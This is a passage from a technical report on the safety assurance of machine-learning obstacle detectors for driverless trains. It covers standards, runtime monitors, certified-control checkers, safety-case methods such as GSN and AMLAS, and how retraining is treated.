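Under clause 7.3.4.9 of EN 50716, when software components of different integrity levels work together, all of them must be treated as having the highest level present, unless the supplier has evidence that the lower-level components cannot interfere with the higher-level ones. For example, without this evidence, a Basic Integrity network that shares its software with a SIL 2 checker must also meet SIL 2, and the NR rating then applies to it.

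The evidence should cover two kinds of interference:

- **Spatial:** one component changes safety-related data that another uses. The network might overwrite the memory that holds the checker's speed limit.
- **Temporal:** one component takes so much processor time, or so much of another shared resource, that the other cannot work safely. An image with hundreds of possible objects could keep the processor busy while the checker waits.

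The supplier should also consider how the components exchange data and share hardware, and show that the system can reach a safe state in time if it detects interference. Any software that keeps the components apart, such as an operating system that divides up memory and processor time, must also meet the highest level. Putting the checker on its own computer, as CENELEC's safety bag requires, removes much of this work.

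Non-interference protects the checker from the network's faults, but it does not make the network's answers correct. If the train depends on the network to find people, separating the software does not lower the network's SIL, because the network still carries out the safety function.

### Monitors that watch the network

A runtime monitor checks for signs that the network may be wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring the sensor data, the surroundings, the flow of data, the model itself (for instance its response time) and the model's outputs. Some monitors check each input separately, while others check for slow drift over many inputs.

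Dario and colleagues divide monitors by what they are meant to catch: conditions outside the ODD, inputs unlike the training data, and errors by the network itself. They demonstrate all three on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

The monitor for conditions outside the ODD uses rules, for example that the aircraft must be within three nautical miles of the runway and rolled by no more than ten degrees. Dario and colleagues consider such monitors suitable for verification and certification. When they applied their rules to an existing set of 12,212 training images, only 64% passed, and they removed the rest before training. A railway could write similar rules for location, speed and light.

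The rules cover only conditions that onboard equipment measures. The runway system's ODD also requires clear daylight and good weather, but the data set has no record of weather or lighting, so the monitor could not check either.

The second monitor is meant to detect unfamiliar inputs. For each image, it calculates the brightness, saturation, amount of edges, and entropy, which measures how varied the image is. It rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. Such a monitor could detect glare or thick fog, but a small figure between the rails would hardly change these properties of the whole image.

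Even familiar images will sometimes fail this check. If each property independently rejected 1% of ordinary images, the four together would reject 3.9%. At ten images a second, that is about 1,400 rejected images an hour, so the train could not brake for every one.

An unfamiliar image is not necessarily dangerous. Lin and Dutta (2025) make this point in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, and instead of flagging unfamiliar inputs, they predict from a vehicle's expected path whether it will break a safety rule. A worse problem for a railway is that a network can miss a person in an ordinary image.

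**Uncertainty estimates.** Some monitors use the network's own confidence score and reject low values. Others run several separately trained networks and treat disagreement as a warning. Dario and colleagues note that neural networks are often too confident when they are wrong. Networks that draw a box around each object also score only the boxes they draw, so a person the network misses completely gets no score. A network that classifies the whole image as "obstacle" or "no obstacle", like the one Gleirscher and colleagues analysed, gives a score even when its answer is "no obstacle".

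**Checks on the output.** *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) describes a simulated car that compares the outputs of its camera, lidar, radar and combined detector. It checks each of the six pairs of outputs for three kinds of error (a missed, misplaced or misclassified object), making 18 tests. A disagreement shows that at least one output is wrong, but may not show which. The comparison can't detect the error if both outputs miss the same person.

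A monitor can also check one detector's output over time. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) wrote a rule requiring a pedestrian detector to keep its confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames for anything it classifies as a pedestrian within 30 metres. They generated a monitor from the rule and ran 200 simulated drives. The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary drives. In the 100 difficult ones, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's processor time.

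The data include only 31 failures, so the monitor could be missing up to 19% of failures at 95% confidence. Yang and Wang calculate that it could also raise false alarms on as many as 3.6% of ordinary drives.

The rule is also better at catching a detector that loses a person than one that never identifies them. In one drive, glare hid a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor caught this because the detector had already been tracking them. In both failures the monitor missed, the detector had classified a pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a further rule against calling a real pedestrian a statue, but it needs a record of what each object really is, which a simulator has and a train does not.

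*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor trained to predict when a detector has missed a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision model. It is trained to make the two match when the detector finds everyone and differ when it misses someone, so a poor match triggers a warning.

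The monitor was tested on 2,693 everyday photographs containing people. The detector alone found 64.3% of the people. With the monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. Three methods that look for unfamiliar inputs reached only 65.1% to 65.5%, which supports the objection that recognising unfamiliar images is different from recognising images in which the detector has missed people.

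The improvement was much smaller in rain, snow and fog, where the figure rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unfamiliar kinds of image, including sketches, cartoons and bad weather, the average rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%, although Zimmermann and colleagues claim in their conclusion about 85% for new kinds of image as well. The monitor also has to run a second large model, and they have not yet measured the delay this adds. Even in the best case, the detector missed about 15% of people in images that the monitor had accepted.

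### Certified control for train signs

In certified control, the learned component must supply evidence for its answer, called a certificate, and a small conventional program checks that evidence. Engineers then need to verify only that program. Roßbach and Leuschel (2023) built such a checker for a railway task in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*.

The task was to recognise three German shunting signs, Sh0, Sh1 and Wn7. Sh0 means stop and the other two allow the train to pass, so confusing them is dangerous. All three contain two similar half-circles, at different angles. The process has four steps:

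1. A neural network finds a sign and gives the checker the image, the type of sign and a box showing its position.
2. The checker cuts out the box, converts it to grey and finds the outlines of shapes.
3. It looks for two shapes that do not overlap, have the expected size, and are similar in area and direction.
4. It accepts the sign if the angle of the shapes is close to 0 degrees for Sh0, 45 for Sh1 or 90 for Wn7.

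Roßbach and Leuschel tested this with three sizes of network on 28,283 artificial images containing 43,638 signs. They made the images by distorting a few pictures of signs and pasting them onto photographs taken from trains.

| Network | False detections without / with checker | Correct detections without / with checker | Share of signs found without / with checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 / 2 | 25,514 / 21,714 | 58% / 50% |
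| Small | 3,545 / 3 | 26,790 / 22,831 | 61% / 52% |
| Medium | 5,944 / 0 | 22,728 / 20,460 | 52% / 47% |

The checker removed nearly all false detections in about 0.7 milliseconds per sign, but it also rejected between 10% and 15% of the correct ones. It did not recover signs that the network had missed, which Roßbach and Leuschel say other measures have to cover. The results come from artificial images made from a few pictures, which suit a checker that looks for fixed shapes, so results on real, dirty signs could be worse.

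In a follow-up, *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) combined the checker with a map. Their "safety shield" contains the position of every signal. It ignores signals reported anywhere else and stops the train if the network finds none where one should be. They simulated 500 runs through a shunting yard for each arrangement, using images from real videos.

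| Protection | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled (simulation units) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6 |
| Checker | 63.2% | 221 |
| Map | 82.8% | 248 |
| Map, and checker that cannot reject stop signals | 80.4% | 247 |
| Map and checker | 63.0% | 217 |

The unprotected train was safe only because it hardly moved, since the network kept reporting stop signals that did not exist. Adding the full checker to the map made the train less safe than it was with the map alone. Gruteser and colleagues traced this to signals that first allowed the train to pass and then changed back to stop. The map check was already satisfied by then, so when the checker wrongly rejected the new stop signal, the train ran past it.

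A checker should therefore be able to withdraw permission to move, but not cancel an instruction to stop. When Gruteser and colleagues prevented the checker from rejecting stop signals, most of the harm disappeared. For an obstacle detector, this means a checker may overrule "no obstacle" but needs much stronger evidence to overrule "obstacle".

### Can a simple checker find a person?

The sign checker works because a sign has a fixed shape and the network has already located it. When the network reports clear track, there is no location to check. People also stand, crouch, lie down and carry umbrellas, so a short list of shapes can't cover them. According to this objection, detecting the person is the hard part of the task, and any checker that could do it would be as complex as the network.

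One reply is that the checker only has to find something solid in the train's path, not recognise people. A conventional program can attempt this much simpler task with lidar, but it needs evidence too, since the one in Schäfer and Cichon's trial lost large cubes.

Another reply is to require positive evidence that the track is clear. Roßbach and Leuschel mention "no objects on the track for 100 metres" as the kind of requirement a certificate might have to meet. The network could submit laser measurements of an unbroken stretch of track, and the checker would confirm that they reach far enough and leave no gaps. If the evidence were incomplete, the train would slow down, and the checker would not have to identify the cause.

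This idea has the advantage that even a low obstacle can hide a long strip of ground. For a sensor three metres above level track, a crouching person 0.8 metres high and 232 metres away hides about 84 metres of ground behind them. But the sensor's line of sight meets the ground at an angle of only 0.7 degrees at that distance, and 0.2 degrees at 860 metres, the stopping distance from 120 km/h. Vegetation, snow and small changes in gradient would also leave gaps. The approach looks more promising for slow trains in yards and depots than for fast trains on open lines.

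Another option is to accept a complex checker, such as a second learned model. *RailVQA* (2026) gives a railway example in which a detector reports no objects in 20 consecutive frames. A larger model that interprets images and text then examines the frames and finds a bicycle lying across the rails. But its instructions included a warning that the detector often overlooks bicycles and a direction to ignore the detector's report. One success after such a strong hint is little evidence of how often the model would find real obstacles, or report false ones, in service.

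A second learned model can still be useful, but the supplier has to treat it as another detector and measure how often both models miss the same person. None of these studies demonstrates a simple conventional checker that finds people at a fast train's stopping distance.

### When stopping is not safe

Nearly all these arrangements stop or slow the train when there is doubt, so they prevent accidents but also cause unnecessary stops. Thomas and Conrad list avoiding unjustified emergency braking as one of the safety goals for driverless trains. Hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor, and passengers on a stranded train may climb out onto the track. A train that stops in a smoke-filled tunnel may be in more danger than one that keeps going.

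On the example line described earlier, 100 encounters per million train-hours depend on the detector, and every miss is fatal. A monitor that reduced the detector's failure rate from 5% to 1% would save four lives per million train-hours. If it also stopped each train unnecessarily once every 100 hours, it would cause 10,000 false stops over the same million train-hours. The monitor would then cause more deaths than it prevented if more than one false stop in 2,500 led to a death.

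By the same figures, only about one in 2,500 of the monitor's stops would be for a person the detector had missed. Control centre staff would soon expect false alarms and might release the train without looking carefully.

A graded response reduces unnecessary stops. Yang and Wang distinguish between stopping, switching to a backup and continuing in a restricted way, such as at lower speed. If a detector reports a person, the train should brake at once. If a monitor reports only that the camera is dirty, the train could slow to a speed at which its other sensors are sufficient and continue to the next station. The designers have to show that those sensors are sufficient at that speed, including in any tunnel on the way.

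## How is the safety case put together?

By this stage, a supplier might have a target failure rate, records of the training data, a report on 299 test encounters and a second detector that can also apply the brakes. An assessor has to judge whether all this makes the train safe enough. A railway safety case has six parts, which help the assessor find each document, but the supplier still has to explain why the documents together support the conclusion.

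*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector misses at most 1% of people". Evidence, such as test results, establishes facts that people can trust. An argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim. It is easy to leave out, because a long test report can look convincing even if nobody has explained what it proves.

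### Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing a safety argument as a diagram. Goals contain claims, strategies explain how a claim breaks down into smaller ones, and solutions refer to the evidence. Context and assumption nodes hold supporting information. Written out as text, a fragment for the obstacle detector might look like this:

- **Goal 1:** Release 4.2 of the detector fails in at most 1% of encounters in service.
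  - **Context:** The ODD of the example line. A failure means that the detector does not report a person in time for the train to stop.
  - **Strategy:** Measure the failure rate in staged encounters, then show that the result applies in service.
    - **Goal 2:** The detector fails in at most 1% of encounters like the staged ones.
      - **Solution:** Report on 299 independent encounters without a failure (95% confidence).
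    - **Goal 3:** The staged encounters match those in service.
      - **Solution:** Comparison of light, weather, posture and distance in the tests with two years of records from the line.
      - **Assumption:** The records include every common kind of encounter.
    - **Goal 4:** The trains run the same release as the tests, on the same hardware.
      - **Solution:** Version records, and a comparison of outputs on 10,000 stored images.

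If Goals 2, 3 and 4 are true, Goal 1 must be true too. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) builds its arguments this way, with strictly logical steps between claims, so that generalising from limited evidence happens only at the bottom of the argument. The assessor can then concentrate on whether each solution supports its goal. The weakest point in this fragment is probably the assumption, because railways rarely record people who get clear of a train in time. The diagram makes this problem hard to overlook, though it does not solve it.

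The fragment covers only the measured failure rate. Adler and Kläs (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, would add a branch about what the developers did to reduce that rate. They propose a generic argument of this kind instead of tables like Table A.3, which list techniques for each SIL.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) points out that GSN gives little guidance on whether the evidence is sufficient, and that teams sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

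### The six stages of AMLAS

A supplier can write the safety argument while developing the network, rather than afterwards. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS), published in 2021 by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York, divides this work into six stages. At the end of each stage, the developers fill in a ready-made argument pattern with the evidence they have collected.

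| Stage | What the developers must produce | Example for the obstacle detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component that do not depend on the technology | Detect people in time to stop, failing in at most 1% of encounters |
| 2. Safety requirements | The same requirements in terms that machine-learning engineers can work with | A maximum miss rate per image at each distance |
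| 3. Data management | Data requirements, a report justifying them, and data for training, internal tests and verification | Crouching people at dusk in all three collections, filmed on different journeys |
| 4. Model learning | The model, a log of design choices and internal test results | The frozen network and the reasons for its design |
| 5. Model verification | Verification results and a log of how the team obtained them | Tests on recordings that the developers have not seen |
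| 6. Model deployment | Integration test results and a log of erroneous outputs | Runs on a train with working brakes, and a record of every miss |

In the third stage, the developers set requirements for the relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness of the data. For example, images from a different camera than the one on the train would be less relevant. If the network fails a requirement at any stage, the developers go back to an earlier stage.

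AMLAS takes the system's safety requirements as given, so the supplier needs separate evidence that a limit of 1% is correct. It also assumes no particular weaknesses of AI, so the developers have to work out what could go wrong with a camera network.

### Extending AMLAS to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. A supplier might use it for the energy-saving speed controller described earlier, but it would not suit the obstacle detector, which learns from labelled images. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt AMLAS for reinforcement learning in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* and call the result AMLAS-RL.

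The largest change is in the third stage. The program generates its own data as it learns, so plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the three data collections. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers. The developers also have to record the reward function, because the program may earn a high reward in an undesirable way. In the fifth and sixth stages, the teams look at sequences of actions as well as individual ones.

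Imrie and colleagues demonstrated the process on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a destination before its energy runs out.

| | Missions that reached the destination | Average time in unsafe zones | Missions with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 60% | At most 20 steps (on any mission) | At most 10% |
| Developers' 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.9 steps | 7.6% |
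| Verification team's 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 steps | 5.4% |
| Verification team's 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 steps | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random trials but struggled near the obstacle in the targeted ones. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to the third stage.

The example also shows how evidence can fall short of a claim. A vehicle with a true success rate of only 58% would score 60.2% or better in about one in 12 sets of 1,000 trials. The failure is no more certain, since a vehicle with a true success rate of exactly 60% would score 57.6% or worse in about a quarter of sets of 250 trials. And an average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones does not show that every mission stayed below 20. An argument written in GSN should expose these gaps, because someone has to state the exact claim that each test result supports.

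### The size of a complete example

Borg and colleagues (2023) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians in front of a car. Their article, *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, is 69 pages long. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, call the safety argument huge even though SMIRK has a very restricted ODD. They say it is still unclear whether the argument is complete and detailed enough.

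A railway ODD would need a much longer argument, especially if the supplier divided it into micro-ODDs with separate requirements and tests. Reusing an existing argument saves some of the work. According to Imrie and colleagues, a later project for a small autonomous vehicle built on AMLAS and SMIRK, but it applied only three of the six stages, and did so after the learned component existed.

### From a crash rate to a missed frame

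A complete argument also has to connect the safety of the vehicle with the performance of the neural network. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* contains one sample claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles, and another that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. Salay and colleagues object that the templates don't explain how the 87% affects the crash rate.

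Their own template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), fills this gap. The analyst lists the situations in which errors by the detector could cause a crash and calculates a limit for each:

crash rate ≤ Σ (frequency of the situation × chance of a dangerous run of errors × chance that the errors cause a crash) + allowance for situations not on the list

The analyst then divides each situation by conditions that affect the detector, such as rain, and works out how many frames the detector must miss to cause danger. This gives a set of limits on the miss rate, each traceable to the crash rate.

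Salay and colleagues worked through one situation, a car approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. The detector uses lidar and processes ten frames a second.

1. The car's tracking software remembers the stopped car until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames. In the worst case, an interruption in braking of five more frames then leads to a crash. The detector therefore has to miss the stopped car in at least 14 of the 55 frames in the longest approach.
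2. In tests, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and in 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. With a margin for sampling error at 99% confidence, the limits are 6.7% and 11.0%.
3. If misses are independent, the chance of at least 14 in 55 frames is about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 485 in crowded ones.
4. Crowded scenes make up at most 4.3% of the total. Weighting the two results gives an overall limit of about one dangerous run of misses in 10,000 approaches.

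Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car every 500 metres and calculate a crash rate of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. At 40 km/h, the car approaches 80 stopped cars an hour, so this upper limit is equivalent to one crash in about 125 hours of driving. The true rate could be far lower, since the calculation is deliberately cautious, but no assessor could accept the detector on this evidence.

Although the detector missed slightly fewer cars in crowded scenes, these scenes account for 89% of the calculated risk because the sample included only 67 crowded frames. If the detector had kept the same miss rate over 1,479 crowded frames, the total risk would have fallen to about a ninth of its value. A supplier can therefore use ISCaP to find where more test data would strengthen the argument most.

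Salay and colleagues acknowledge that misses in successive frames may not be independent. For a train, the supplier could replace the calculation from frames with a measured failure rate per encounter and keep the rest of the structure.

### The five pillars of the safe.trAIn argument

The safe.trAIn project developed the most detailed argument described so far for a learned obstacle detector on a regional train. The project chose the 1% target mentioned earlier to make the detector as good as a driver overall. Zeller (2025), in the keynote *safe.trAIn*, equates the probability of failure on demand with 1 − recall, where recall is the share of real obstacles that the detector finds. The project planned to measure recall on a set of scenarios with known correct answers.

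The argument has five pillars:

| Pillar | What it should achieve | How the project approached it |
|---|---|---|
| Processes | Cover every part of development that matters for correct behaviour | A list of 22 AI safety concerns |
| Redundancy | Reduce missed obstacles by combining imperfect components | Cameras and lidar, with both AI and conventional detectors |
| Understanding of causes | Show that the system gives the right answers for the right reasons | Railway and perception experts review its behaviour |
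| Testing | Meet an acceptable criterion for coverage | Real recordings and a virtual test field |
| Monitoring in service | Compensate for remaining uncertainty and changes in the surroundings | Detection of objects outside the ODD |

The designers balance the pillars so that each can make up for weaknesses in the others. For example, the project accepted that nobody can fully explain how the whole system reaches its answers, so the experts examine individual components and the tests provide further evidence.

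One of these examinations measured how much the concepts "vehicle on the rails" and "human on the rails" contributed to a network's "obstacle" answer. Their scores were identical, which Zeller interprets as a sign that the network was using context common to both. The network might have been responding partly to the track itself, so a reviewer would want to test this further. The project had no clear guidelines for interpreting such scores.

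### The 22 safety concerns

An AI safety concern is an underlying problem, specific to AI, that could make a system less safe. The project took its list from published research and adapted it to driverless trains. The supplier has to show that it has dealt with each concern sufficiently. The table groups all 22 concerns by the kind of evidence that Zeller and Schnitzer describe.

| Evidence | Concerns |
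|---|---|
| Reviews, documents and established development practice | Inadequate ODD; poorly planned performance requirements; insufficient development documentation; too little transparency for users and others; untrustworthy data sources; poor understanding of the data; poor model design; integration problems |
| Measurements of the data | Discriminatory bias; inaccurate labels; insufficient representation of the ODD; inappropriate splitting into training and test sets |
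| Measurements of the network | Over- or underfitting (learning the training examples too closely or not well enough); lack of explainability; lack of robustness |
| Tests on the final hardware or in the field | Hardware problems; problems with data in operation |
| None, because the project judged the concern irrelevant | Concept drift (a change in what counts as a correct answer) |
| No sufficient evidence by the end of the project | Problems with synthetic data; unreliability in corner cases; uncertainty; data drift |

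The project dismissed concept drift, arguing that obstacles change little because people will not evolve within the life of a train. That is reasonable for people, but new kinds of vehicle could appear at level crossings.

### Turning a concern into a checkable requirement

"Lack of robustness" is too vague to test. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, describe the four steps that the project used to make such concerns checkable:

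1. Choose the concerns that apply to the system.
2. Break each one down into goals for a particular component and its surroundings.
3. Write requirements for each goal that the component either meets or fails.
4. Apply measurements and corrective measures at the appropriate stage of development until it meets them.

The method is illustrated with a network that marks which pixels in an image belong to the track. Its performance is measured by the overlap between the pixels it marks and those marked in the correct label. If 80 pixels are marked in both and 100 are marked in at least one, the score is 80/100, or 0.8.

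| Concern | Goal | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate labels | The labelling process is sound | Labellers pass a test on the written guidelines |
| Inaccurate labels | Developers know how label errors affect the network | Training on deliberately altered labels changes the score by at most ε |
| Synthetic data | The network performs similarly on real and synthetic images | The scores differ by at most ε |
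| Synthetic data | The network processes both kinds of image similarly | The patterns of activity inside the network differ by at most ε |
| Lack of robustness | The network copes with conditions such as dust on the lens | The score under each condition is at least *v* |
| Lack of robustness | Deliberate attacks need no further evidence | A team with safety, AI and railway expertise approves the reasons |

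Labellers need the guidelines because without them one person might mark only the metal rails and another the whole track. Unlike the others, the requirement about attacks can be met with just an approved explanation, because the project team had judged in its risk analysis that it was extremely unlikely that anyone would design an image to deceive the train. An assessor could reasonably question that judgement for an open line, where anyone can put up a sign beside the track.

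The letters ε and *v* stand for thresholds that the project had not defined, according to Fraunhofer IKS, which helped to link the measurements to the GSN argument. The partners could therefore judge only qualitatively whether a measurement supported a goal. They expected to be able to judge this numerically once someone derived thresholds for a real system.

### What remained open

Zeller and Schnitzer identify four concerns for which the project could not provide sufficient evidence:

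- **Synthetic data.** The project had a theoretical argument for dealing with the gap between synthetic and real images, but could not show that the gap was acceptable. Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that has shown this.
- **Corner cases.** Developers would need a method for finding the rare, difficult situations within the ODD, and would then have to show that the network copes with them. They would also need a reliable monitor for situations missing from the training data.
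- **Uncertainty.** The network may lack knowledge, the image may contain too little information, or the scene may lie outside the network's intended use. The project did not address this concern.
- **Data drift.** Methods exist for detecting changed conditions and declining performance in service, but the project had not applied them to its detector.

These gaps weaken the idea that the pillars compensate for each other. The testing pillar depends on synthetic images of corner cases because real recordings are scarce, but nobody could show that the synthetic images were good enough. Monitoring is supposed to catch what the tests miss, but the monitor for unfamiliar situations was not reliable enough.

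The partners submitted the GSN argument and the test reports for a concept assessment, and DIN confirms that such assessments took place. An assessor can judge from these documents whether the reasoning is sensible, but cannot judge whether the evidence is sufficient without thresholds. A favourable opinion would therefore not amount to approval of the detector.

### The SAFEXPLAIN lifecycle

SAFEXPLAIN, an EU research project that began in October 2022, worked on some of the same problems for cars, spacecraft and trains. The AI-on-Demand Platform's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) describes the railway application, in which learned components detect people and obstacles on the track and near the train doors.

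According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, which covers work up to March 2024, the project defined a safety lifecycle for machine learning. The lifecycle includes choosing training and validation data, training the network and using it in operation. The project also designed different architectures for networks that only provide additional safety information, networks that intervene in managing safety, and networks that carry out the safety function.

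SAFEXPLAIN worked on the uncertainty that safe.trAIn left open. Its tools check whether an input differs from the training data, whether the network is trustworthy even on familiar inputs, and whether the input contains enough information, which it may not when objects overlap.

CORDIS reports that "relevant entities in the domain" had already assessed the lifecycle positively, but does not name them or give their criteria, so the report is weak support for a railway safety case. Even a detailed approval would show only that the development process was suitable, and a particular detector developed this way could still miss too many people.

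### Is the list complete?

Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that lists of AI safety concerns may be incomplete. They consider the lists comparable to established methods of identifying hazards, and recommend adding any concerns specific to the application. This is a fair defence, since nobody can prove that a conventional hazard list is complete either. But railways have used many decades of accidents to correct their conventional lists, and they have hardly any such experience with learned detectors.

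ISCaP quantifies incompleteness. Salay and colleagues refer to an American catalogue of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles. An analyst could use the remaining 0.6% as a starting point for the incompleteness allowance, if crashes caused by human drivers are a good guide to those caused by automated drivers. A railway would need a similar catalogue of encounters.

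Testing whole encounters also helps, because it can reveal a weakness that nobody listed. If such a weakness made the detector miss 3% of people, a test of 299 representative encounters would have a more than 99.9% chance of revealing it. If it made the detector miss only 0.1%, the chance would be about 26%. The list is therefore most valuable for rare weaknesses, although these are also the easiest to overlook when writing it.

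### Who chooses the thresholds?

Schnitzer and colleagues leave the thresholds to a team of safety, AI and railway experts. They warn that fixed limits for a single component can create false confidence, because the component's effect on the whole system may be unclear. They also accept that addressing every concern does not show how likely the system is to cause harm.

Calculation can replace some of this judgement. In the stopped-car example, the limit of 14 missed frames was calculated from the car's brakes and tracking software, so an assessor can check it. Nobody can calculate an acceptable share of wrong labels this way. Such thresholds seem to need expert judgement, which the encounter test helps to check. If the experts tolerated too many wrong labels, the detector should miss too many people in the test, unless the errors also affect the test labels.

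### Can a convincing argument be false?

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) reports the criticism that safety cases can give a false sense of assurance, because they are hard to write adequately and hard to review effectively. The supplier writes the case and wants the product approved, so it has a reason to look for favourable evidence.

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, requires the authors to look for objections too. Chen and colleagues explain that these objections, called defeaters, appear in the argument alongside the claims. The authors must either answer each one or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. Defeaters for the GSN fragment might include:

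- **Against Goal 2:** The testers staged all 299 encounters on two curves, so the results are not independent.
- **Against Goal 3:** All the actors wore orange vests, unlike most people on the line.
- **Against Goal 4:** The software on the train shrinks images differently from the test software.

Assurance 2.0 also restricts each step of the argument to one of five types. An author can make a claim more concrete, replace it with an equivalent or more useful one, divide it into smaller claims, support it by calculation, or support it with evidence. Changing "the detector is safe" to "the detector fails in at most 1% of encounters" makes the claim more concrete. The author must then justify the step with a further statement, called a side claim, which in this case gives the reason 1% is safe enough.

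The aim is what Bloomfield and Rushby call indefeasible confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion. This is a very demanding standard for a detector that has not yet been used on a line through a winter. Chen and colleagues find that Assurance 2.0 still has practical difficulties with defeaters, confirmation bias and measuring confidence. A supplier could also fill its safety case with objections that are easy to answer, so it would be better for someone independent to write them.

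### Stating confidence in numbers

Even when an argument is written honestly, readers can miss how quickly small doubts add up. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of each of Goals 2, 3 and 4. If the doubts are independent, the assessor can be about 86% sure that all three goals are true (0.95³). If the doubts are linked in the worst possible way, the figure is 85%.

The effect is much larger with 22 concerns. If the doubts are independent, an assessor who is 95% sure that the supplier has dealt with each concern is only about 32% sure that it has dealt with them all. To be at least 95% sure of all 22, however the doubts are linked, the assessor would have to be about 99.8% sure of each. An unresolved concern does not necessarily make a detector dangerous, so 32% is not the probability that the train is safe. But such a low figure is a good reason to distrust a safety case that presents 22 separate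 approvals as near certainty.

Methods that state confidence explicitly can at least show where the doubts are. The conservative Bayesian method described earlier does this for a failure rate, but its result still depends on how sure the assessor was before the test. Salay and colleagues attach 99% confidence limits to some of the measurements in their example, but acknowledge that they have not yet accounted for confidence systematically throughout the argument.

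## What happens when the model or its surroundings change?

A safety case applies to one release of a detector under stated conditions. After approval, the supplier may want to retrain the detector because it missed a person, and the railway line will change as trees grow and people find new places to cross.

Retraining and changes on the line weaken different parts of the argument. In the GSN fragment for release 4.2, retraining removes the support for Goals 2 and 4, because the 299 encounters and the comparison of outputs concern the old release. A change on the line doesn't affect those results, but it undermines Goal 3, the claim that the staged encounters match those in service.

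### Changing software under EN 50716

CENELEC's rules for changes are in clauses 6.6 and 9.2 of EN 50716. Clause 9.2 covers every change, however minor. For a function with a SIL, the process is roughly as follows:

1. Before starting work, the supplier decides whether the change is major or minor and records the reasons. The assessor evaluates this decision.
2. The supplier analyses the change's impact on the hardware, software, people and surroundings, and works out which verification, validation and assessment to repeat. Several small changes can together require a complete retest.
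3. The supplier obtains authorisation before implementing the change.
4. The developers return to the appropriate phase of the lifecycle and carry out all the later phases again.
5. The supplier repeats validation, regression tests (which check that whatever worked before still works) and assessment to the extent that the SIL requires. Revalidation may cover only the changed components, all the affected ones or the complete system.
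6. The supplier installs the new release with a procedure for going back to the previous one, and keeps a record of which trains have it.

This works well when a programmer corrects one line of code. A reviewer can compare the old and new versions, find every function that uses the line, and often show that the rest of the program is unaffected.

### Why retraining is different

Retraining can change any of a network's parameters, and, as Thomas and Conrad explain, nobody can trace those parameters to particular requirements. Suppose a supplier adds 500 images of crouching people and retrains the detector. Comparing the old and new parameters will not show whether it still finds people who are standing, so the supplier has to treat the whole network as changed. Retraining may also affect anything that relies on the network, including a monitor trained on the old network's internal values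 and any measurement of how often two detectors miss the same person.

A new release can miss fewer people overall and still miss some whom the old release detected. Suppose the old release misses 20 people in 1,000 encounters, and the new one detects 13 of those 20 but misses five people whom the old one detected. The miss rate falls from 2% to 1.2%, but if all five were lying down, the new release has created a new hazard. A regression test should therefore compare the releases encounter by encounter.

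*Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig, 2025), the assessment company TÜV Rheinland's final report from the safe.trAIn project, describes dangerous malfunctions that tests had revealed but developers could not correct. Often they could not adjust the training precisely enough to avoid unwanted side effects. The project added a section called "Section 2½" to its technical safety report for such uncertainties.

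Designers can limit how much evidence a change invalidates by using separate networks. If one network finds the track and another finds people, retraining the second leaves the first unchanged. The supplier can keep the evidence for the track network but has to test the combination again.

A new version of a support tool is easier to justify, because the developer may reuse the old evidence after showing that the differences are harmless. CENELEC suggests showing this with a credible list of the changes and an analysis of the checks already performed on the new version. Release notes might supply the list for a compiler, but a developer cannot tell from a list of added images how a retrained network's behaviour has changed.

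Both sets of rules can apply at once. If a supplier upgrades its training framework, it must justify the new version as a T3 tool, but nothing on the train has changed yet. When the supplier uses the framework to retrain the detector, it also changes the delivered software.

### The safe.trAIn pipeline

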